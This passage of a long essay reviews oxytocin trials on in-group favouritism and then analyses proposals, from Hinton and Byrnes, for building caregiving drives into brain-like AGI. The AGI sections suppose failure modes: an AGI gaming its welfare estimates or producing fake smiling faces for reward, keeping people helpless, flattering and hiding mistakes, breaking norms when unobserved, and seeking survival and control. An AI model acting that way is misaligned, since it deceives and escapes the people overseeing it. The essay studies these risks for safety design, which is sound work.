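A much larger trial, *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* (Zhang, Gross and colleagues, 2019), gave some players a reason to attack. It recruited 480 men for 80 contests, each between three attackers and three defenders. In half of the contests all six men took oxytocin, and in the other half all six took a placebo.

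In each round, every player received 20 units and decided how many to put into his group's pool. If the attackers' pool was larger than the defenders', the attackers took everything the defenders had kept. Otherwise, everyone kept what he had not contributed. Money in the pools was lost either way. For example, if each attacker contributed 5 units and each defender 4, the attackers would win 15 to 12. They would divide the defenders' remaining 48 units, leaving each attacker with 31 and each defender with none.

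Oxytocin made players in the attacking groups more likely to contribute nothing. Average contributions across both roles fell from 7.08 to 6.28 units, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Taken alone, these results could mean that oxytocin made the men more peaceful.

But attackers on oxytocin won about as often as those on the placebo (24.8% compared with 26.6%). They wasted less money on attacks that failed, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.58). The three attackers' contributions also became more alike, especially in earlier rounds, and they were better at attacking when the defenders had recently been weak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that oxytocin helps a group coordinate for its own benefit, even at outsiders' expense.

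This seems to conflict with the 2010 finding that oxytocin affects defence but not offence. The formula offers one way to reconcile the two findings. An attacker who cares more about his teammates has a reason to plan attacks better, even if his attitude to the defenders has not changed. Oxytocin might also have improved learning from feedback, which would help the attackers even if they cared about the same people as before.

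The evidence for better coordination is modest. Oxytocin's effect on the similarity of contributions was small (η² = 0.022) and only just significant (p = 0.041). The defenders had also taken oxytocin, so changes in how they played could explain some of the attackers' success in timing their attacks.

### Trials in which outsiders also gain

In these games, one group can usually gain only at the other's expense. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* (Terris, Beavin and colleagues, 2018) argues that this competition may produce much of the bias, and that oxytocin makes people respond more strongly to the competition. It cites several trials without such competition in which oxytocin led people to benefit both insiders and outsiders.

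In one of these trials, oxytocin increased Jewish Israelis' empathy for Palestinians in pain but did not change their empathy for other Jewish Israelis. In a Chinese trial, by contrast, oxytocin strengthened men's brain responses to pained expressions on Asian faces but not on white ones. The trials differed in their measures and groups, but it is hard to see how a simple increase in αI could explain both results.

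Terris and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that oxytocin increased trust in insiders without reducing trust in outsiders. This result is more consistent with the "tend and defend" account.

Other trials suggest that the effect depends on how people make a decision and on what others expect of them. Ma and colleagues (2015) reported that oxytocin had opposite effects on cooperation between groups, depending on whether people decided intuitively or after reflection. Zhang and colleagues leave out this difference when they cite the study as evidence that oxytocin limits cooperation to insiders. Marsh and colleagues (2017) found that oxytocin could reduce xenophobic people's rejection of outsiders when combined with a social norm of generosity. If oxytocin makes people conform to those around them, its effect on how they treat outsiders will depend partly on how the rest of their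 group treats outsiders.

### Oxytocin that people release themselves

Terris and colleagues measured oxytocin in the blood of 399 men and women before and after a group activity, rather than giving it by nasal spray. Some people belonged to existing groups, such as a church or a military training corps, and sang, marched or worshipped together. The others were randomly assigned to a "red" or "blue" group and played a drawing game, talked or sang. Oxytocin rose in about half of the participants.

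Everyone then played two games with members of both groups. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars, and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. In the dictator game, one player alone decides how much to give.

| Average offer in dollars | To insiders | To outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, oxytocin rose | 5.24 | 5.26 |
| Ultimatum game, oxytocin did not rise | 5.29 | 4.98 |
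| Dictator game, oxytocin rose | 4.34 | 3.88 |
| Dictator game, oxytocin did not rise | 4.21 | 3.72 |

In the ultimatum game, people whose oxytocin rose treated insiders and outsiders equally. In the dictator game, they favoured insiders by 46 cents, almost as much as the other participants did (49 cents). Terris and colleagues suggest that oxytocin reduces bias when people have to consider another person's point of view, as they do when judging whether an offer will be accepted.

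However, the dictator game is the better measure of αI and αO, because the giver does not have to worry about a refusal. In the ultimatum game, a person might make outsiders a fair offer simply to avoid losing the money. The title's claim that oxytocin "eliminates" bias is therefore too strong. The researchers also did not control whose oxytocin rose, and people whose oxytocin rises during group activities may differ from others in many ways. Finally, oxytocin levels in the blood may not reflect levels in the brain.

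### Women and testosterone

Most of the trials on group conflict tested only men, even though the account based on them was inspired by mothers. In *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024) gave 102 women and 102 men either 24 IU of oxytocin or a placebo. The participants played 30 rounds in teams of two, with each oxytocin team facing a placebo team.

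Each player received 2 units per round and could keep or invest them. If one team had more investors than the other, both of its members received 5 units, even if only one had invested. Before each decision, players could send everyone a non-binding signal of their intentions.

The researchers also measured testosterone in the players' saliva. In men on the placebo, changes in testosterone predicted how willing they were to invest for their team, and oxytocin greatly weakened this relationship. Women showed no clear link between testosterone and investment, and oxytocin's effects on them did not depend on testosterone.

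These results give little support to the idea that oxytocin simply makes everyone fight harder for their group, but they are not a strong basis for a new theory. The difference between the sexes had an odds ratio of 5.11, below the minimum of 6.71 that the researchers calculated their sample could reliably detect. They had not registered their analysis in advance. The game also does not separate αI from αO, because investing could help a teammate and deny the rivals their bonus at the same time.

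### Why small trials can mislead

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Mierop, Mikolajczak and Béna (2020), in *How can intranasal oxytocin research be trusted?*, cite an estimate by Walum and colleagues (2016) that human trials of intranasal oxytocin had an average power of 16%.

Low power causes researchers to miss real effects, but it also makes their positive results less trustworthy. As an illustration, suppose researchers test 100 possible effects of oxytocin, of which 20 are real, and accept a 5% chance of a false positive:

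| Power | Real effects detected | False positives | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 16% | About 3 | 4 | About 56% |

The true share depends on how many of the tested ideas are correct, which nobody knows. Low power also makes the real effects that researchers find look larger than they are, because in a small sample only an unusually large difference reaches significance.

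Mierop and colleagues reviewed 117 articles on oxytocin sprays in healthy adults. They focused on interactions, where oxytocin's effect depends on something else, such as a person's sex or the situation. Nobody had tried to replicate most of the published interactions, and most of the attempts to replicate the others failed.

If oxytocin promotes in-group favouritism, it affects the treatment of insiders and outsiders differently. Such a difference between effects, called an interaction, is especially hard to detect. Researchers need about 130 people in total to have 80% power to detect a medium-sized difference (*d* = 0.5) between an oxytocin group and a placebo group. If oxytocin has that effect on how people treat insiders but none on how they treat outsiders, and each person meets only one kind of target, researchers need about 510 people to detect the difference between the two effects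 with the same power. They need fewer if each person judges both kinds of target, as in Terris and colleagues' study.

### The trust effect that did not replicate

In 2005, Kosfeld and colleagues reported that 24 IU of intranasal oxytocin made people more willing to trust strangers with money. Leng and colleagues describe the Kosfeld paper as the most cited ever published on oxytocin.

A 2015 review found that six studies had failed to replicate the result. The senior author of the 2005 paper and other researchers then planned a large replication. They registered their methods and main analyses in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. The results, which Declerck and colleagues published in 2020, did not support the general claim that oxytocin increases trust.

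Oxytocin could still promote in-group favouritism despite this failure. It could affect trust in teammates but not in strangers, and averaging over different situations could hide such an effect. But the trials of group conflict used similar sprays and games, and often small samples. If these methods produced a misleading result about trust, they could have done so for group conflict too. The idea that oxytocin works only in some situations also needs its own tests, because researchers can nearly always find some difference between the situations after a failed replication.

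More recent evidence has not settled the matter. Barton, Pruin and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-response effects of exogenous oxytocin on social cognition*, reviewed trials published up to March 2025 on emotion recognition, empathy and trust. Most trials used 24 IU and generally reported improvements, but many results conflicted. In emotion-recognition trials that compared several doses, effects appeared at 8, 24 or 40 IU in different studies, with no consistent pattern. The review did not examine group favouritism, so it does not replicate De Dreu's work.

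### Does the spray reach the brain?

An oxytocin nasal spray could change social behaviour directly only if enough of the hormone entered the brain. Mierop and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 0.005% of a nasal dose reaches the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. The usual dose of 24 IU is about 40 micrograms, so at most about 2 nanograms would reach that fluid. Similar quantities can affect a rodent when infused directly into its brain, but a human brain is hundreds of times larger.

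The timing is also uncertain. One study found raised oxytocin in this fluid 75 minutes after a spray but not after 45 minutes. Yet volunteers in the trials that Mierop and colleagues reviewed typically began their first task after about 45 minutes. Another study found that behavioural effects were strongest between 45 and 70 minutes.

Oxytocin from a nasal spray also enters the blood, where it rises far above normal levels and can act on organs throughout the body. Leng and colleagues describe an experiment that compared 40 IU in the nose with 10 IU in a vein. Both reduced activity in the amygdala, even though little oxytocin crosses from the blood into the brain. A spray might therefore affect the brain indirectly, by acting on the body. Such an effect could still be real, but we would learn little from it about what oxytocin does when a parent's own brain releases it.

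The effect of oxytocin also depends on the recipient's hormonal state. The ewes and rats that became maternal after an infusion of oxytocin had first received oestrogen. Young men given an oxytocin spray in a laboratory have had no such treatment, so even if the spray reached their brains, it might not reproduce what happens in a new mother.

### How confident can one be?

The evidence is strongest for rodent mothers, whose maternal aggression changed when researchers altered oxytocin or the neurons that respond to it. In humans, a modest increase in αI is plausible, because it fits the 2010 games, the judgements of Dutch men and the meta-analysis of trust. But several of these results come from overlapping groups of researchers, and the methods have a poor record of replication. The effect is somewhat more likely than not to exist, but is unlikely to be large.

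The evidence that oxytocin makes people dislike outsiders is weaker. Few experiments have let volunteers hurt outsiders without also helping their own group, and the game with two pools, which came close, showed no such effect.

In a better trial, each person would decide separately whether to give money to insiders, whether to give it to outsiders, and whether to pay to take it from outsiders. The trial would include women, compare competitive with peaceful situations, and fix its main analysis in advance. To detect a small effect (*d* = 0.2), even a simple comparison of oxytocin with a placebo would need about 800 people, far more than any of the group-conflict trials described here included.

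## What could a designer of brain-like AGI copy and redirect toward humans?

In August 2025, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI companies should give their models "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. The only example he could find of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it was a mother and her baby. He thinks the arrangement could last, because most AI systems that cared about people would not want to remove the instinct and let people die.

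Hinton has since repeated the proposal, saying "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests more broadly that researchers who want AI to share human goals should learn from all kinds of caregivers, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers.

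### Objections to an AI mother

In *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) calls Hinton's idea sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. The animal evidence supports part of her complaint. Fathers, older siblings and virgin females probably use much the same brain network as mothers, so "caregiving drive" would be a more accurate name for what Hinton wants to copy.

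Boran also reports that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. According to illuminem, he replied that developers should hard-wire simple guardrails such as "empathy" and "submission to humans". His proposal resembles the biology in that genes specify much of the caregiving network. But a machine can't submit to humans unless it can tell what a human is and what humans want, and nobody can simply write those concepts into its code.

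The philosopher Paul Thagard, as summarised by Boran, objects that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. One reply is that hormones affect caregiving by changing the brain, and a program might make equivalent changes without them. Oxytocin, for example, seems to briefly let the auditory cortex learn from pup calls. A programmer could get a similar effect by raising a learning rate for a few minutes. Even in animals, the chemistry is not completely fixed, since prairie voles born without a working oxytocin receptor still raise their young.

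Researchers do not know everything these hormones do, so a copy based on the known effects could leave out something important. This reply also does not show that a computer would feel anything. Edge's *Caring Machines* agrees that concern for others probably grew out of parental care, but doubts that anyone will soon reproduce the subjective sense of emotion in a machine. A designer worried mainly about safety can leave open whether the machine feels anything, because people's safety would depend on what it tried to do.

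Boran adds that machines can at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing once the machine's incentives change. Her point is especially relevant to today's leading AI models, which have no counterpart to the caregiving network. These large language models learn mainly by predicting text, and developers then train them on people's ratings and on tasks that a computer can check.

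These models can sound caring. *In praise of empathic AI* describes giving ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments, and reports that its expressions of empathy seemed to avoid some of the usual human pitfalls. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* notes that people can experience AI responses as empathic even though the system can't feel another person's pain. But a model can learn to write kind sentences without any drive to improve the reader's life. A brain-like AGI would need such a drive as part of the system that determines what it finds rewarding.

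### Learning and steering

The most detailed proposal for building one comes from Steven Byrnes, the AGI safety researcher who questioned what oxytocin does in the auditory cortex. His *Two subsystems*, part of a series on the safety of brain-like AGI, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random, so its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains specific instructions that evolution wrote into the genes. For example, one set responds to a lack of food by causing hunger, making eating more rewarding, and reducing fertility and sensitivity to pain.

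The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards. Byrnes suggests that the cortex learns in roughly similar ways in squirrels and humans. The two animals learn to do different things largely because their steering subsystems reward different things. A squirrel's, for example, rewards burying nuts in autumn.

The caregiving network fits this division fairly well. The MPOA is in the hypothalamus and can support care in mice with no experience of pups, while the auditory cortex has to learn the range of pup calls. But the steering side also changes during life. Pregnancy adds connections to the MPOA's galanin neurons, and a male mouse's MPOA loses some of its inhibition after he mates and lives with his pregnant partner. A designer who copied the steering subsystem as a fixed program would miss these changes.

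In an AGI, the closest equivalent of the steering subsystem would be the reward function, the code that calculates how good or bad each outcome is. Byrnes expects developers to include a drive such as curiosity, because the AGI may not learn well without it, but he doesn't expect them to include compassion by default. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, as evidence that intelligence can exist without them. Developers would include such instincts only if somebody figured out how the instincts work and persuaded developers to add them.

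### The symbol-grounding problem

Suppose a father gets a text saying that his daughter has broken her arm. He can't see or hear her, but his heart starts to race. His cortex learned everything he knows about his daughter, arms and text messages during his lifetime, and stores it as unlabeled patterns of connections. His genes can't specify in advance which pattern will mean "my daughter is hurt", but something must still connect that pattern to the innate reaction in his hypothalamus. How that connection gets made is the symbol-grounding problem.

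A programmer would face the same difficulty. A trained AGI might have an excellent concept of human suffering somewhere among billions of learned numbers, but the programmer has to write the reward function before those numbers exist. Byrnes lists, as one possible ingredient of an AGI, a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but says nobody knows how to implement it.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses imprinting in geese to show how a solution might work. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and follows it around. Byrnes proposes that a simple visual detector responds to anything roughly like a mother, including a boot or a box. The detector's signal trains a predictor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. When the critical period ends, the training stops, and the predictor's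 output can then reward the gosling for staying close to that object.

Although the detector is crude, the predictor learns what one particular animal looks like, and its output goes to a place that the genes can specify in advance. Byrnes has not checked this account closely against research on imprinting, so it is best read as an example of a mechanism that could work.

### Byrnes's proposed answer

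Byrnes applies the same idea to human social behaviour in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first published in 2024 and reissued as a 2026 preprint. His proposal has five parts:

1. **Detectors.** Simple circuits in the steering subsystem respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of the same species.
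2. **Predictors.** A learning algorithm finds patterns in the cortex that tend to be active when the flag comes on. These patterns can later switch the flag on by themselves, so a text message about the daughter is enough.
3. **Attention.** The detectors also draw attention to the person. The predictors learn only while attention is there, which stops them from linking the flag to an unrelated daydream.
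4. **Reading feelings.** Another predictor has learned from the observer's own experience which patterns go with pleasure or displeasure. When the flag comes on, the brain briefly disregards signals from its own body. For a fraction of a second, the predictor's output reflects how the other person seems to feel.
5. **Friend or enemy.** A separate setting determines whether the other person's pleasure feels good or bad to the observer. The observer's level of arousal, which reflects how important the encounter seems, determines how strong the feeling is.

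The predictors have to affect the reward itself, as Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* (2025) with the example of a spider. If a person's brain produced an unpleasant signal only while the spider was visible, they could stop it by closing their eyes. Because the brain can also produce the signal when the person believes a spider is near but can't see it, they have a reason to deal with the spider. Likewise, a friend's suffering can remain unpleasant after the friend has left the room.

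A simple formula summarises the proposal. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

*r* = *C* × *F* × *A* × *P*

Here *r* is the reward to the observer. *C* is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off. *F* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, *A* is the importance of the encounter, and *P* is how the other person seems to feel, from −1 to 1.

| Situation | *C* | *F* | *A* | *P* | Reward *r* |
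|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is in pain | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| The friend recovers and is happy | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| An enemy is in pain | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Someone who seems unimportant is in pain | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.04 |
| The observer does not register the sufferer as a person | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Byrnes is very sure about the detectors and predictors and fairly comfortable with his account of attention and reading feelings, but he describes the friend-or-enemy circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best. His case is theoretical, and the work includes no experiment with an artificial agent.

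Byrnes guesses that the flag could be in one of the small cell groups of the medial preoptic hypothalamus, the region that contains the MPOA. He also expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. The care and attack cells in mice do this, which is somewhat encouraging, but they control responses to pups, and nobody has shown that they sort adults into friends and enemies. Byrnes also accepts that rats could help each other without reading feelings in the way he proposes. A rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

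The proposal also leaves out the bond between parent and child. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists love as one of several drives that probably have their own circuits, but does not try to explain it. His formula describes sympathy for people in general, whereas Hinton's AI mother would also need a strong and lasting attachment to the people in her care. A designer who wanted to add that attachment would have to start from research on animal parents, including their behaviour that nobody would want in an AGI.

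### Which features are worth copying?

| Feature | What it does in animals | Possible software counterpart | Copy, change or omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude detectors refined by learning | Smell, sound and touch start a response to pups; experience makes it more accurate | Fixed detectors for signs of a human, which train a predictor | Copy, with a wider range of cues |
| A lasting state that biases many actions | Makes approach and care more likely, and aggression less likely | A stored setting that changes the value of many actions at once | Change: keep it on permanently |
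| Reward from the recipient's welfare | Contact with pups and retrieving them are rewarding | Reward based on how well a person is estimated to be doing | Change: reward welfare instead of contact |
| Stabilisation by experience | Makes care less vulnerable to hunger, stress and unfamiliar places | Training in varied conditions, followed by slower learning | Copy, but allow correction |
| An opposing attack circuit | Drives attacks on pups | A drive that makes harm to a person rewarding | Omit |
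| Gating by hunger, stress and crowding | Reduces care or triggers attacks when conditions are poor | Concern that falls when computing power or energy is short | Omit |
| Selective bonding | Limits care to one infant or partner | Extra concern for an owner or regular user | Omit as a drive; assign duties separately |

**Detectors.** The main lesson from rodents is to use several kinds of cue, so that losing one does not end care. An AGI might combine faces, voices, movement and written language. Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem needs sensory processing separate from the learned kind, because genes don't determine where the brain will store a learned concept. An AGI would benefit from this separation for the same reason. Separate detectors would also make it harder for the AGI to stop recognising people as a side effect of learning something else.

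However, an AGI's detectors would have to respond to humans, a different kind of being. Brains evolved to recognise members of their own species, and for an AGI the closest equivalent might be another AGI.

**A lasting state.** Galanin neurons affect approach, grooming and aggression together, so a single change makes many kinds of action more caring. A designer should be careful not to copy only part of this state. Stimulating only these neurons' output to the VTA made virgin male mice keener to reach pups, but the mice then attacked them. Similarly, an AGI with a strong drive to engage with people but no matching drive to treat them well could be worse than one that ignored them.

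Animals also need to leave the caring state to eat, sleep and mate. An AGI would not need to, so its concern for people could stay active while it worked on other tasks.

**Reward.** The experiments on virgin mice suggest that the brain rewards touching a pup, and perhaps getting it to the nest, rather than the pup's welfare. This works well enough in a nest, since a pup that its mother touches often is usually warm and fed. An AGI with the same kind of reward might seek contact with people whether or not the contact helped them, much as an app can hold a user's attention without improving their life.

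Rewarding welfare directly, as Byrnes's circuit does, avoids this problem. But it requires an estimate of how a person is doing, and it may be easier for the AGI to raise the estimate than to improve the person's life.

Mice that have spent time with pups are less likely to attack them when hungry. Training an AGI in many different situations before giving it any power might make its concern for people similarly robust. But training cannot replace an underlying drive to care. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that the brain promptly unlearns a desire that fails to predict reward.

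Designers would also have to choose when an AGI's predictors stop learning. If they froze the predictors early, any mistakes would be permanent, as when a gosling imprints on a boot and keeps following it. If the predictors kept learning, the AGI's idea of who counts as a person could drift. The safer compromise is probably to slow the learning and let people outside the system check and correct it.

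**Attack.** Leaving out the attack circuit is the easiest of these decisions. Byrnes suggests in *Social drives 2* (2025) that designers could make the friend-or-enemy setting always positive. In the formula, *F* could then never fall below zero, and another person's pain would never be rewarding. He thinks the AGI could still resist bullies out of sympathy for their victims. The mouse evidence also suggests that care and aggression can be separated.

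Byrnes's circuit infers other people's feelings using predictors trained on the observer's own, so an AGI that had never felt anything like spite might fail to recognise it in someone else. He thinks the AGI might need a very low level of such emotions, perhaps only during training, unless designers can find another way to teach it to recognise them.

**Hunger, stress and crowding.** Reducing care in bad conditions can make evolutionary sense for an animal that may have another litter later. People have no reason to want this in an AGI. The equivalent of a hungry mouse would be a system that became dangerous when it ran short of electricity, or when too many people needed its help. Shortages would limit how many people it could help and should affect its plans, but they shouldn't change how much it cared.

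**Bonding.** Selective care makes sense for a ewe with one lamb and limited milk. An AGI that bonded with its owner in the same way might neglect everyone else, and greater concern for insiders can harm outsiders even without hostility towards them. Designers could still give an AGI duties to particular people, just as a nurse has duties to her own patients without believing that other patients matter less.

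### Failing to see a person

Even with well-chosen features, the circuit could fail. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes calls the reward that comes from a friend's apparent pleasure or displeasure "Sympathy Reward" and describes several ways it goes wrong in humans.

Sympathy may not start at all if the observer isn't paying attention, or attends to something that doesn't trigger the flag, such as a person's deformity instead of their face. It may also not start if the observer thinks of the person as an enemy or as unimportant, or believes the person is doing better than they really are. Each of these causes corresponds to a term in the formula. Byrnes gives the example of indifference to the suffering of slaves.

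An AGI would have many chances to make the same mistake. It might meet most of the people it affected as rows in a database or as a number in a forecast. If its detectors had learned from faces and voices, these people might never switch on the flag. When virgin male mice attacked silicone dummies, their response depended on details such as legs and a tail, which a designer might not have thought to include. Detectors for humans could similarly fail unexpectedly with someone whose face is covered, who uses a speech synthesiser, or who speaks a rare language.

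The obvious response is to test the detectors on unusual cases and to train the predictors on written and statistical descriptions of people. Humans can learn to respond to such descriptions. The women in Batson's experiment felt concern for "Kayla" after reading one article about her. But people often react less to large numbers of victims than to one, so an AGI that copied human sympathy closely might still undervalue large groups.

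### Caring about the wrong things

The flag can also turn on when it shouldn't. Byrnes's examples include concern for the welfare of teddy bears and, in his opinion, the engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts to help LaMDA, Google's language model. He has no view on whether insects are sentient, but says that if insects aren't, people who campaign for their welfare are wasting their time and money.

These mistakes do humans relatively little harm, but they could be more serious for an AGI that could manufacture the things it mistakenly cared about. Suppose its detectors responded to animated human faces. It could then produce millions of smiling characters far more easily than it could cure a disease, and its reward function might count each one as a happy person. Narrower detectors would reduce this risk but make the AGI more likely to overlook real people. No setting removes both errors, so a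 designer has to decide which to tolerate more. When resources are plentiful, wasting some on teddy bears is clearly better than ignoring a human.

### Looking away from suffering

A sympathetic observer finds another person's pain unpleasant, and can end the unpleasantness by helping or by thinking about something else. In the table, a friend in pain gives the observer a reward of −0.4. Suppose that helping halves the friend's pain, so that *P* rises to −0.25, and takes an effort worth −0.1. The total reward is then −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. If the observer thinks about something else instead, *C* becomes 0 and so does the reward, which is a better result for an observer who cares only about *r*.

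Byrnes thinks the main puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety can hold a person's attention against their will, that love may also contribute, and that people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

A female mouse could likewise move away from a pup's unpleasant calls, but the reward of contact gives her a reason to approach.

An AGI could solve this more directly by keeping a permanent record of the people it knew about and its latest estimate of how each was doing. *C* would then stay at 1 whether or not the AGI was thinking about them. Ignoring the friend would leave the reward at −0.4, worse than the −0.3 from helping.

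This would not be a complete solution, because the AGI could still convince itself that the friend was fine, and it might avoid learning about new people who needed help. Designers would need a source of information about people's welfare that the AGI could not easily influence, which is hard to arrange if the AGI is more capable than the designers.

### Being manipulated by displayed emotion

Anyone who responds to emotion can be manipulated by people who fake it. Byrnes notes that this gives people a reason to exaggerate their feelings, or even to make themselves feel something strategically. A user could get dangerous help from a sympathetic AGI by pretending to be desperate. A genuinely unhappy person could also draw its attention away from others who suffered more quietly.

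This is a particular problem for Hinton's analogy. A baby controls its mother largely by crying, which works because babies are bad at lying and usually want things that are good for them. If adults could control an AGI by showing distress, the people best at faking it might have the most influence.

An AGI could partly protect itself by judging a person's situation from several kinds of evidence, as a mouse uses smell to check what it has heard. It could also consider how its help affects everyone else. Byrnes points out that sympathy can lead someone to help one person in a way that harms another, or to relieve pain now in a way that causes greater harm later. An AGI motivated by sympathy would therefore still need to reason carefully about whom to help and how.

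### Infants are not consulted

A mouse carries a stray pup back to the nest without checking whether the pup wanted to leave. This is reasonable, because a newborn mouse away from the nest will usually die. The same behaviour would be oppressive toward human adults. An AGI that copied it might stop people from climbing mountains, changing careers or joining a risky political protest, and count each intervention as a rescue.

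Rewarding people's pleasure could make this worse. Byrnes observes that Sympathy Reward by itself favours slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, or forcing them into a machine that gives them pleasant experiences. It can also lead people to give others what they themselves would want, without noticing that the others want something different.

Designers could try to base the reward on whether people get what they choose rather than on how they feel. This is closer to what Li means by preserving human agency. But "choice" is another learned concept without a label, and it may be harder to connect to a detector than pleasure is, because a manipulated choice can look identical to a free one, while a smile looks much the same from one day to the next.

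### Care that ends when offspring grow up

Parental care in most mammals is temporary, and young rodents have to survive alone soon after weaning. If an AGI's concern depended on signs of infancy or helplessness, it might care least about healthy adults. Batson's results suggest that people have a similar bias, since his volunteers felt the least concern for the adult student.

An AGI of this kind might also have a reason to keep people helpless. A parent's work is normally finished when the child can manage without it, but an AGI that found caregiving rewarding in itself would lose that reward if people became more independent. Hinton argues that an AI mother would choose to keep her instinct, but she could keep it and still stop applying it to people she regarded as grown up, or prevent them from growing up.

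The concern should therefore depend on someone being human, not on their being young or weak. The AGI should also get no extra reward for helping when the person could do just as well without it. Such a system would have little in common with a mother mouse, except that another individual's welfare can be rewarding to both.

### Could a wish for approval correct these faults?

Byrnes's main answer to several of these problems is a second drive, "Approval Reward", which he describes in *Social drives 2*. It makes a person feel good when someone they care about seems to think well of them, and bad when that person seems to disapprove. He argues that it comes from the same circuit as sympathy. When someone makes eye contact, the observer's flag comes on while the other person is thinking about the observer, so the circuit often responds to how people feel about the observer in particular.

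Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward leads people to seek credit, follow social norms and take pride in being a certain kind of person. It would oppose the worst forms of paternalism, because most people would be horrified to learn that somebody had secretly drugged a friend to cheer them up. It also gives people a reason not to ignore suffering, since they want others to see them as compassionate. He believes that in humans it usually overrides the more extreme demands of sympathy when the two conflict. But his evidence is mostly everyday experience, and he has no measurements of how strong the two drives are.

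Byrnes acknowledges that the desire for approval can make people flatter others, hide mistakes and compete for credit. He also says powerful people tend to surround themselves with admirers because constant approval is pleasant. A powerful AGI might do the same, or try to change people so that they approve of whatever it does.

The drive also might not work when nobody is watching. Byrnes expects people to feel at least a weak reluctance to break a norm in secret, because the situation resembles others in which someone caught them. He compares this to feeling nervous while sitting on a sealed box that contains a large spider. But he also gives reasons to expect people to break norms when they are confident of getting away with it, and a very capable AGI could be that confident much more often than a human is.

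Approval Reward also fits awkwardly with Hinton's picture. People care most about the approval of those who seem important to them. Byrnes writes that his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. If humans were the babies, an AGI mother might look after them without caring what they thought of her.

Designers might avoid this by giving every human's approval a high fixed weight, however weak or ignorant that person seemed to the AGI. No known animal works this way, so the rodent experiments and human experience can't show what would happen. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes says he did not mean to suggest that building an AGI with Approval Reward is definitely a great plan.
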